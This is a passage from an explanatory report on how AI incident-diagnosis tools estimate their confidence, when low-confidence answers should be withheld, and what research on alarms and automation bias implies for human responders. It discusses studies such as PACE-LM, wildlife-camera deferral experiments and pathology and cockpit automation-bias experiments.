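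Models from different companies don't necessarily give independent answers. When three models predicted before the work began whether a task would succeed, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

### Rules over the evidence

Software can instead calculate a score from the record of the investigation, as *ARGUS* does, but a thorough investigation can still reach the wrong answer. JustDiag, the tool that reports alternatives, marks a case as resolved only when the leading hypothesis has strong support, the agents have assessed enough of its claims, and no important conflict or gap remains. Bi and colleagues report that 61 of 66 incidents met this standard, although the average diagnosis score was only 57.7. Because JustDiag marks nearly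 every case as resolved, that status can't separate many good answers from bad ones.

Strict rules also cast doubt on correct answers. In 33.1% of the failures that Wang and colleagues recorded on one system, GPT-5 named the right cause without complete evidence, so a rule requiring complete evidence would have flagged all of these diagnoses as doubtful.

The amount of supporting evidence may also depend on what the agent looked for. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) gave agents a function that collects observations supporting a chosen suspect. When the suspect was wrong, the agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus kept it after 83% of calls to this function. A rule that counted supporting observations would have raised the score of these wrong answers.

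Rules also need to treat missing data carefully. As Ghosh notes, a query that times out, returns only part of the data or covers the wrong period is not evidence that a symptom is absent.

### PACE-LM, a score built for incidents

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines a model as judge with a company's incident history. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft. They wanted a confidence score that would work with any diagnosis tool, so their method needs only the incident description and the text of the proposed cause. They could not use methods that depend on token probabilities because OpenAI did not disclose these for GPT-4 at the time.

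One of their examples shows why an engineer would want such a score. Machines in a cloud service became unreachable when they tried to upgrade their operating system. Test machines started normally but failed after a reboot. The cause was a fault in the operating system's code, which put processors into the wrong groups during start-up. GPT-4 instead blamed outdated firmware, the built-in software that controls a machine's hardware, and recommended upgrading it. The diagnosis sounds reasonable because old firmware can cause this kind of failure, but an engineer who followed it would have spent time upgrading firmware on machines that would still have failed.

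PACE-LM handles a diagnosis like this in four steps.

1. **Retrieve similar incidents.** A language model converts each incident description into a list of numbers, such that similar descriptions get similar lists. The software picks the closest past incidents, about 15 on average, together with their known causes.
2. **Ask whether they suffice.** GPT-4 reads these incidents and the new description, without the proposed cause. It writes several short analyses of whether it has enough information to judge, and then answers yes or no several times for each analysis. The share of yes answers is the sufficiency score.
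3. **Rate the proposed cause.** GPT-4 now sees the diagnosis too. It writes new analyses of whether the diagnosis contains false information, how far the past incidents support it, and whether it is detailed enough to guide an engineer. It then gives numerical ratings, which the software averages.
4. **Convert both scores to a confidence.** The researchers use a separate set of incidents with known causes to find the conversion that gives the lowest expected calibration error. If diagnoses with a low sufficiency score and a high rating were right 25% of the time in that set, a new diagnosis with similar scores should get a confidence near 25%.

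The analyses in step 2 were necessary. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it gave low scores to most incidents, however informative the history was. The sufficiency score also helped, because a rating alone was misleading. When the sufficiency score was low, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

| Version of the method | Expected calibration error for GPT-4's diagnoses |
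|---|---|
| Both scores, with the fitted conversion | 0.082 |
| Both scores, without the fitted conversion | 0.118 |
| Rating only, with the fitted conversion | 0.157 |
| Rating only, without the fitted conversion | 0.261 |

For diagnoses from four weaker setups, the full method's error was between 0.053 and 0.084. Errors this low do not establish that the scores are useful. GPT-4, the most accurate of the five setups, was right 43.4% of the time, so scoring every one of its diagnoses 43% would have given an error close to zero.

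The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers compared diagnoses from the top confidence band, 80–100%, with the true causes, and at least three had to agree on a rating. They rated 86% as clearly or very similar, about twice the overall rate of 43.4%, though different judges produced that overall figure. The reviewers did not rate diagnoses from the lower bands, so the evaluation gives more support for trusting a high score than for distrusting a low one.

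For the main results, GPT-4 judged whether each diagnosis was correct by rating its similarity to the true cause from 1 to 3, and the researchers counted an average of 2.3 or more as right. They chose this cut-off using human labels, but GPT-4 also wrote the best diagnoses and estimated their confidence, so all three steps could share a blind spot. Automatic marking can go wrong, as in an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) where a model correctly described a file-upload failure but missed the configuration change that caused it. Two measures of shared wording still gave the answer high scores because it repeated much of the description. GPT-4 compares meaning and should do better, though it might also give credit for a well-described symptom.

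The numbers of incidents don't add up either. Zhang and colleagues report a total of 121,308, but the 98,308 for retrieval, 2,000 for fitting the conversion and 3,000 for testing fall 18,000 short of that. The fitting set is probably missing a zero, since 20,000 incidents there would make the total correct. A bigger concern is that they don't say whether the incidents used for retrieval happened before those used for testing. If some happened afterwards, the test gave the method information that a responder could not have had.

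### What has changed since 2023

Newer models are not always better at estimating their own confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but that the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst. Calibration also varies greatly with the task. On filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On logic problems, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured an error of 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 before it solved a problem and 0.47 afterwards. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so working through the problem made its confidence less reliable. A good result on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to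 how reliable the same model's confidence will be in an incident.

A score now has to cover a whole investigation, which is the larger change. Suppose an agent chooses which service is faulty and then what is wrong with it, and each choice has a 50% chance of being right. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both are right, but this assumes the choices are independent. If both depend on reading the same log correctly, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 50%. If they can never both be right, it is zero. Lin and colleagues use a similar example to show that accurate confidence at every step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the result. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

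The kind of tool an agent uses may affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a small model on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% after it was trained with a search engine. On one set of mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 97% to 87% after it was trained to run code. They suggest that search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer look supported, whereas running code gives a definite result. Searching a log for timeouts is probably more like web search, since the bookshop's logs contain timeouts every night.

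Xuan and colleagues trained small models with rewards for accurate confidence as well as right answers, which reduced calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a limit to this approach in text-based games. Its agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at the same task would fail. A diagnosis tool with the same limit might warn Ines that it often gets database incidents wrong, but be unable to tell whether tonight's answer is wrong.

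Researchers disagree about how useful stated confidence is without such training. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it useful for ranking, but far too high to read as a probability. Kaddour and colleagues found that the programming agents they tested could barely rank their results by stated confidence.

There is little evidence from diagnosis itself. Jansson and colleagues report that the six practitioners who read the tool's reports at Westermo found its uncalibrated confidence value hard to interpret, but wanted to see low and medium values early in the report. The study had no independently confirmed causes, so the researchers could not test whether the confidence values were right.

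### Incidents without a precedent

Calibration describes an average, so a tool can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about new kinds of incident. Suppose a tool gives 100 diagnoses with 80% confidence. Ninety concern familiar problems, and 78 of those are right. Ten concern new problems, and two of those are right. The tool is perfectly calibrated across the 100 diagnoses, since 80 are right, but it is right about only 20% of the new problems. If half of the incidents it diagnosed with 80% confidence next month were new, only about 53% of those diagnoses would be right.

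PACE-LM is strongest on familiar problems. Zhang and colleagues explain that it can verify a recurring cause directly from past incidents. In their example of a correct high-confidence diagnosis, machines with a particular type of processor kept losing contact after reboots. For a new problem, the sufficiency question should produce a low score. That works if the past incidents look irrelevant, but not if they share the new incident's symptoms and have a different cause.

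If the bookshop's history contained 15 slowdowns of the payment service, all ended by adding servers, PACE-LM would retrieve them on the night of Ines's outage because the descriptions match. GPT-4 could reasonably rate 15 similar incidents as enough evidence and give "too few servers" a high score. The right answer, the retry setting, would score lower because it had never caused an outage before.

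Such look-alikes do mislead agents. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) tested an agent that searched past incidents by similarity of symptoms. Incidents with the same symptoms sometimes ranked above those with the same cause, and the agent solved fewer cases than it did with no history. As the history grew, near-duplicates also crowded out other incidents. The 15 slowdowns at the bookshop may likewise be no more useful to an agent than a single one.

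A team could try to calibrate its tool separately for new incidents, but it will have few of them, and their labels are the least certain. Ghosh points out that incident reviews mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, and that some incidents never get a definite cause.

Live data can help a tool notice that a past incident doesn't apply. When a retrieved incident did not match the current state of the system, the agent in *A Self-Defining Operator* often ignored it and investigated from scratch. The bookshop's earlier slowdowns might all have followed a rise in the number of shoppers, but that number had not changed on the night of the outage. A tool that compared that night with the earlier slowdowns would have a reason to lower its confidence in "too few servers", however many old incidents supported that answer.

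## What happens when low-confidence answers are withheld?

A tool that can score its own confidence can withhold answers that score below a threshold, leaving Ines to investigate without them. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify a doubtful case.

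Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of incidents for which responders see a list. If the scores help predict which lists contain the true cause, it also raises precision, the share of displayed lists that contain it. Meta accepted lower coverage in exchange for higher precision when it chose to withhold low-confidence answers. But precision alone isn't enough to choose a threshold, because a tool could reach nearly 100% precision by showing only one list a year that was almost certain to contain the true cause.

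### When a list is worth showing

The earlier model, with its 40-minute search and five candidates that take *c* minutes each to check, leads to a rule. A list without the cause wastes 5*c* minutes, and one with the cause saves 40 − 3*c* on average. If *p* is the chance that the list contains the cause, showing it saves time on average when:

*p* × (40 − 3*c*) > (1 − *p*) × 5*c*

This rearranges to:

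*p* > 5*c* / (40 + 2*c*)

The threshold is 12% if each check takes one minute, 42% at four minutes and 71% at eight, so weaker lists are worth showing when checks are quicker.

Suppose the bookshop's tool can sort its lists into two equal groups. Lists in the stronger half contain the cause 60% of the time and those in the weaker half 24%, which averages to the 42% in Meta's backtest. If each check takes four minutes, a strong list saves 8.8 minutes on average and a weak one adds 8.5. Showing every list saves about 0.2 minutes per incident, while withholding the weaker half saves 4.4. The table repeats the calculation for other checking times. Apart from the 42%, the inputs are illustrative.

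| Minutes per check | Threshold | Minutes saved per incident, every list shown | Minutes saved per incident, weaker half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 23% | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 71% | −16.5 | −3.2 |

The two policies are nearly equal when a check takes two minutes, as it did for Ines with the recommendation release. When a check takes eight minutes, even the stronger lists waste time. So a team that makes checks faster should also lower its confidence threshold, or it will keep withholding lists that have become useful.

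Withholding also hides correct answers. Over 100 incidents, withholding the 50 lists with the lowest confidence would spare responders 38 that don't contain the cause, but it would also hide 12 that do.

The gain depends on how well the tool can tell strong lists from weak ones. If every list had the same 42% chance and each check took two minutes, withholding half the lists at random would lose half of the 8.5 minutes. The programming agents that could barely rank their own fixes would be poor candidates for this policy, even if their scores were well calibrated.

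Unreliable checks raise the threshold. If a check passes one wrong candidate in ten, and each such mistake wastes 30 minutes, the threshold rises from 12% to 39% for one-minute checks. For four-minute checks it rises from 42% to 61%, slightly higher than the stronger lists reach.

A tool can also withhold part of a list. A single candidate is worth checking if its chance of being the cause exceeds *c*/40, or 10% at four minutes a check. Suppose a weak list has a 16% candidate at the top and four candidates at 2% each. Checking all five in order would lose 7.4 minutes on average, but checking only the top one would save 2.4. Conformal prediction also drops unlikely candidates, but it doesn't account for how long a check takes.

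### Silence has more than one meaning

At 03:12 Ines looks in the incident channel and finds nothing from the tool. It may have failed to reach the payment database, checked every recent change and found none that fitted, or withheld a list, headed by the recommendation release, that fell below the confidence threshold.

Each possibility calls for a different next step. If the tool could not reach the database, she should look there herself. If no recent change fits, another trigger, such as growing use, becomes more likely. If the list was just weak, she has learned almost nothing about the recent changes and should go through them as usual. One line in the channel would distinguish these cases, for example "Checked 14 changes, no strong candidate, payment database not reachable."

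Withholding an answer is more dangerous when responders take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) give an operator who fails to react as an example of apparent over-reliance on automation. A tool that decides which alerts to display can hide an attack from a security analyst, whereas a responder using a diagnosis tool still knows about the outage when the tool gives no answer.

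### What people do when they know that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of announcing that an AI has withheld its answer. The task was to decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so most of the photographs are empty. The animals in the rest can be distant or camouflaged.

An AI gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell in a middle range. To set the range, the researchers tested combinations of upper and lower limits, looking for high combined accuracy with few deferrals. The system they chose deferred on 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the scores helped identify images it was more likely to get wrong.

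To predict how well such a system will work, developers usually take answers people gave on their own and assume those people would answer the same way after a deferral. The researchers tested this assumption with 198 online participants, who each judged 80 deferred images. Each participant saw 20 images with each kind of message beside them. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. The last two figures in the table are calculated from averages the researchers report.

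| What participants saw with the image | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both the message and the prediction | about 59% |

Participants were reliably more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, and reliably less accurate when shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a hard image and concentrate, but they did not record how long people took, so this is a guess.

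The evidence on why the predictions did harm is stronger. A correct prediction shown without the deferral message raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The images the AI got wrong also tended to be harder for people. Without seeing any prediction, participants gave the same answer as the AI on 69.6% of the images it got right, which left little room for a correct prediction to help. They gave the same answer on only 44.9% of the images it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead more people.

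The experiment gives the bookshop good reason to tell Ines when the tool has withheld an answer, but less reason to hide the list. An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question provides no information, but a list that narrows hundreds of changes to five is informative even if it contains the cause 24% of the time. Ines can also test the listed changes against the bookshop's data, while the participants had only the photograph.

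Bondi and colleagues doubt that these results will hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently than they did for the other participants.

The overlap between what people and the AI found hard may matter more for incidents than the percentages. If a diagnosis tool has low confidence mainly in unfamiliar incidents, withholding its answers removes help when the responder is also struggling. Her search may then take much longer than 40 minutes, so the confidence threshold for showing answers should be lower.

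### False alarms and misses

Research on alarms has compared false alarms (alerts without a fault) with misses (faults without an alert). Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but increases misses. Showing a list that lacks the cause of an incident resembles a false alarm, and withholding a list that contains it resembles a miss.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. One group worked without help, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One of these imperfect alarms gave only false alarms, and the other only missed failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to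 expect.

| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |
| Average time to report a failure | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a correct alarm | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students without an alarm took 0.82 seconds, so the alarm prone to false alarms made people slower than having no alarm. Students with that alarm also became worse at telling failures from normal readings. Students whose alarm missed failures did not do reliably worse on the gauge than students without an alarm. They caught nearly all the failures the alarm missed because they kept watching the gauge themselves.

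False alarms also changed what students did when the alarm was silent. Although this alarm never missed a failure, its users tracked the target less accurately than people with a perfect alarm, even in trials where it made no sound. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the users with false alarms were checking the gauge unnecessarily. One possible reason is that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

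If the same happened during incidents, weak lists would also do harm in later incidents. A responder who had wasted 20 minutes on each of several wrong lists might be slow to open a good one. But part of the delay in the experiment came from students double-checking correct alarms, and a team should want responders to double-check a tool that is wrong in 58 of 100 incidents.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms or misses are worse. Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes one in which student pilots did better with an alarm that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. In another, a simulation of a chemical plant, people reacted more strongly to misses. The result seems to depend on the task, and none of these tasks involved finding the cause of a known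 failure.

Schuler also describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues on whether people ignore an alarm that is usually false. Participants ignored many alarms when they could not check them, but far fewer when they could look up the underlying data, even if looking it up took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Quick checks should therefore help keep responders from dismissing a tool that shows weak lists, though perhaps not in the busiest minutes of an outage.

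### Does the 70% rule apply to ranked lists?

People who write about automation often cite 70% as the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon of 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored most of the comparisons −1 if the aid made performance significantly worse, 0 if it made no significant difference and 1 if it made performance significantly better. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

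Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis in *Separation Management* to help the Federal Aviation Administration decide whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more air traffic controllers. They replaced the scores with effect sizes and left out studies without a suitable comparison. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies contained any negative effects, and both came from the same research group. Rein and colleagues say that without those two studies, they could not have found a crossing point within the data.

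The figure would not fit ranked lists even if it were precise, because a useless list and a useful one can differ in reliability by less than a percentage point. Reliability in these studies is the share of all cases that the aid handles correctly, including those in which it correctly raises no alarm. Suppose the bookshop's tool checks 300 changes, one of which caused the outage, and lists five innocent ones. That is five false alarms and one miss, but the tool correctly left out the other 294 changes, so its reliability is 98%. If the cause had replaced one of the five innocent changes on the list, reliability would have been 98.7%.

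Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft tool. Its reliability was above 65% when they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored, and below 65% when they counted none. They also looked at the share of alerts that were true, which is closer to the precision of a ranked list. That share had no reliable relationship with whether an aid helped, so the data provided no cut-off for precision.

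The 70% figure can't be used to judge whether Meta's 42% is high enough, because top-five accuracy is a different quantity. In the model of checking time, 70% would be the right threshold only if each check took nearly eight minutes.

### Do the remaining answers seem too reliable?

If the bookshop withholds the half of its lists with the lowest confidence, the lists Ines sees will contain the cause 60% of the time instead of 42%. She should trust them somewhat more, but she may trust them too much and stop checking.

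The closest evidence comes from alarms whose reliability varied without any filtering. Schuler combined the results of experiments in which people responded to alarms while doing another task. As the share of true alarms rose, people more often acted on an alarm without checking it. They also checked less when no alarm sounded, as silence became a better sign that nothing was wrong. This is reasonable when alarms are nearly perfect, since checking them wastes time. But if only 60% of an AI's lists contain the cause, two in five still lack it.

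In the model, a strong list saves 8.8 minutes if each check takes four minutes and is always right. If Ines carelessly accepted one wrong candidate in ten, losing 30 minutes each time, the list would add about a minute instead. Careless checks are usually quicker, though. If these careless checks took two minutes each, the list would still save 6.8 minutes, two fewer than with careful checks.

Filtering can also mislead managers. After months of seeing lists that are right 60% of the time, the bookshop might decide to let the tool investigate and act on every incident, without a threshold. It would then be relying on lists that are right 42% of the time, because they would include the weaker ones that nobody had seen.

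### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Security teams have to weigh a missed attack against the time they spend on a harmless alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a paper from January, derive the threshold directly from those costs. An alert deserves investigation if its chance of being an attack is at least:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

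If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. The same reasoning applies to ranked lists. At four minutes a check, showing a list without the cause wastes 20 minutes and hiding a list with the cause loses 28, so a list is worth showing when the probability that it contains the cause is above 20/48, or about 42%.

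Chowdhury and Tanvir applied their threshold to a public collection of network traffic, using two standard statistical models to estimate the chance that each record was an attack. They compared it with a threshold of 50% and with one of 70%, chosen to represent analysts who act only on high confidence. They gave each threshold ten penalty points for a missed attack and one for a false alarm.

| Model | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
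|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

These results come from a program that applied three fixed rules to the data. The paper calls these rules interfaces, but no analyst used them. The researchers describe a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners as future work.

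The simulation shows that a low threshold is much better when misses are penalized heavily, which follows almost directly from the cost formula. It can't show how much calibration contributed, because calibration and the threshold changed together. The proposed interface also has a safety rule that sends uncertain alerts to an analyst even if they fall below the threshold. But an alert counts as uncertain only if its chance is between 45% and 55%, far above the 9% threshold, so the rule has no effect.

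A more serious omission is that the penalty for a false alarm is always one point, whether it is the first of the day or the ten-thousandth. The students in the alarm experiment responded more slowly to real failures after many false alarms. If analysts do the same, some of the attacks counted as caught at the low threshold will wait in a long queue, or an analyst will close them too quickly.

### Withhold, warn or wait for a request

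Withholding low-confidence answers makes most sense when suggestions are slow to check, the tool's scores separate good lists from bad ones, and the responder knows the service well enough to make progress alone. It also spares her the distraction of a wrong list in the first minutes of an outage, when she is already dealing with alerts, dashboards and messages from colleagues. The experiment with wildlife photographs suggests that the tool should still notify her when it withholds an answer.

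Showing the weak list with a warning is better when a check takes only about a minute. In the illustrative figures, this saves 12.6 minutes per incident, compared with 10.1 if the tool withholds the weaker half. A newcomer with no hypothesis may also gain more from a poor lead than an expert would.

A warning works only if responders adjust to it by about the right amount. People in the fact-checking experiment still used nearly half of the low-certainty verdicts, and some engineers ignored the ARGUS confidence label. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, by contrast, people made too little use of a fairly accurate aid that gave an estimate of its certainty with every judgement. As a result, they performed far below what they could have achieved by combining its judgements efficiently with their own.

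Telling people how often an aid is right seems to help in some settings. Schuler describes a study in which participants had to identify targets as friends or enemies, and those who knew how often the aid's warnings were right relied on it more appropriately. In Schuler's own experiment, people with such information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people without it. The bookshop's warning could therefore read "24 of the last 100 lists like this one contained the cause", which Ines can weigh against the time she needs for a check more easily than "low confidence".

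Showing the list only on request lets Ines decide when a weak lead is worth her time. If *R* is the number of minutes she expects her own search to take, the threshold becomes 5*c*/(*R* + 2*c*). At four minutes a check, a list with a 24% chance is not worth opening when she expects to need 40 minutes, but it is worth opening once she has run out of ideas and expects to need more than about 75. This assumes that the list still has a 24% chance by then. If she has already ruled out three of its five candidates, its chance may be much lower, although the list will also take less time to check.

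When a weak list is shown only on request, the responder also forms her own hypotheses before she sees the tool's. But a line in the channel has to tell her that the list exists, and she may not open it if she is tired. Responders would also tend to ask for the list when they are stuck. The people who judged the wildlife photographs followed the AI's predictions more often when they were less sure of their own answers. A requested list therefore needs a quick test beside each candidate, just as an unrequested one does.

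## What does research on automation bias say about operational tools?

A responder who is stuck may accept the first entry in a weak list just to have something to act on. Psychologists began measuring this kind of mistake in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and medical researchers later measured it among clinicians. Both groups distinguish commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from an automated aid, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not point to it.

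Ines would make a commission error if she rolled back the recommendation release because the tool named it, even though her dashboard showed purchases failing on servers that never received it. She would make an omission error if she never checked the scheduled jobs because the tool listed only recent changes, and so missed that the nightly sales report was slowing the payment database. The omission is harder to notice afterwards because restoring the retry setting ends the outage anyway.

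### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, *safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, 2000). Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The student had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in a little over an hour.

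The aid announced these events and recommended a response, but it missed six of them, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
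| Wrong recommendations followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Right responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

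The aid still improved the total score because it was usually right. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. With effects of that size, it would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five. Diagnosis tools fail more often than that, though people would probably rely less on an aid they often saw fail.

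The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its recommendations were right, when both figures were 94%. So an engineer who describes a tool as unreliable may still follow its mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two decades of research on automation bias. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention.

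### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Diagnosing patients resembles incident response more than button-pressing tasks do, because clinicians also work from incomplete evidence. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which a clinician changes a right judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice, which excludes mistakes the clinician would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 6% to 11% from that review.

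They then measured the rate among 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI was a working system that made substantial errors on about half of the images. They counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test requires at least that share of tumour cells.

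In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, the changes did slightly more harm than good, although the AI reduced the average distance from the true percentage by two to three points. The study had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes. An expert who says 24% one week might say 26% two weeks later without any advice.

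A study of mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
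|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped the radiologists, and some of those 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion. Still, the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the 12 correctly.

Such errors also occur outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

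### Why the rates differ so much

The rates range from a few per cent to 65% partly because researchers use different denominators. Suppose the bookshop's tool names a cause in 100 incidents and is wrong in 40. In 20 of those 40, Ines already has the right hypothesis, and in seven of those 20 she abandons it for the tool's answer. Her error rate is 7% of all incidents, 17.5% of the incidents in which the tool was wrong, or 35% of the incidents in which the tool was wrong and she already had the right hypothesis.

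The pathologists' 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, while the students' 65% is a share of wrong recommendations. The students also saw each recommendation as the event happened, whereas the pathologists had already judged every image once without help.

A study comparing cadets with the public has the same difficulty. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer.

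In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice, but that figure is probably far too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44% of rounds, so there should have been about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Only a switch counted as following advice,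 so a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

### Time pressure and workload

In experiments, having less time to check a tool has not consistently made people follow it more often. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time limits and another in which they relied on it less.

In the researchers' own experiment, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The experts made harmful changes in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. In those 19 cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which the researchers interpret as more severe bias. With only 19 widely scattered cases in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

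The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is stronger. The researchers scored how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. An expert who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

The researchers call this movement anchoring, but they acknowledge that moving about halfway towards an independent second opinion is often sensible. The AI also made the experts more accurate overall. Worryingly, though, the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, if less far.

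If the tool estimates how many customers the outage affects, Ines could anchor on that number by settling halfway between it and her own estimate. There is no halfway point between two causes, such as the recommendation release and the retry setting, so anchoring on a cause would look different. She might rule out the release but keep searching the recommendation service because the tool had mentioned it first. The pathology study can't show whether people do this.

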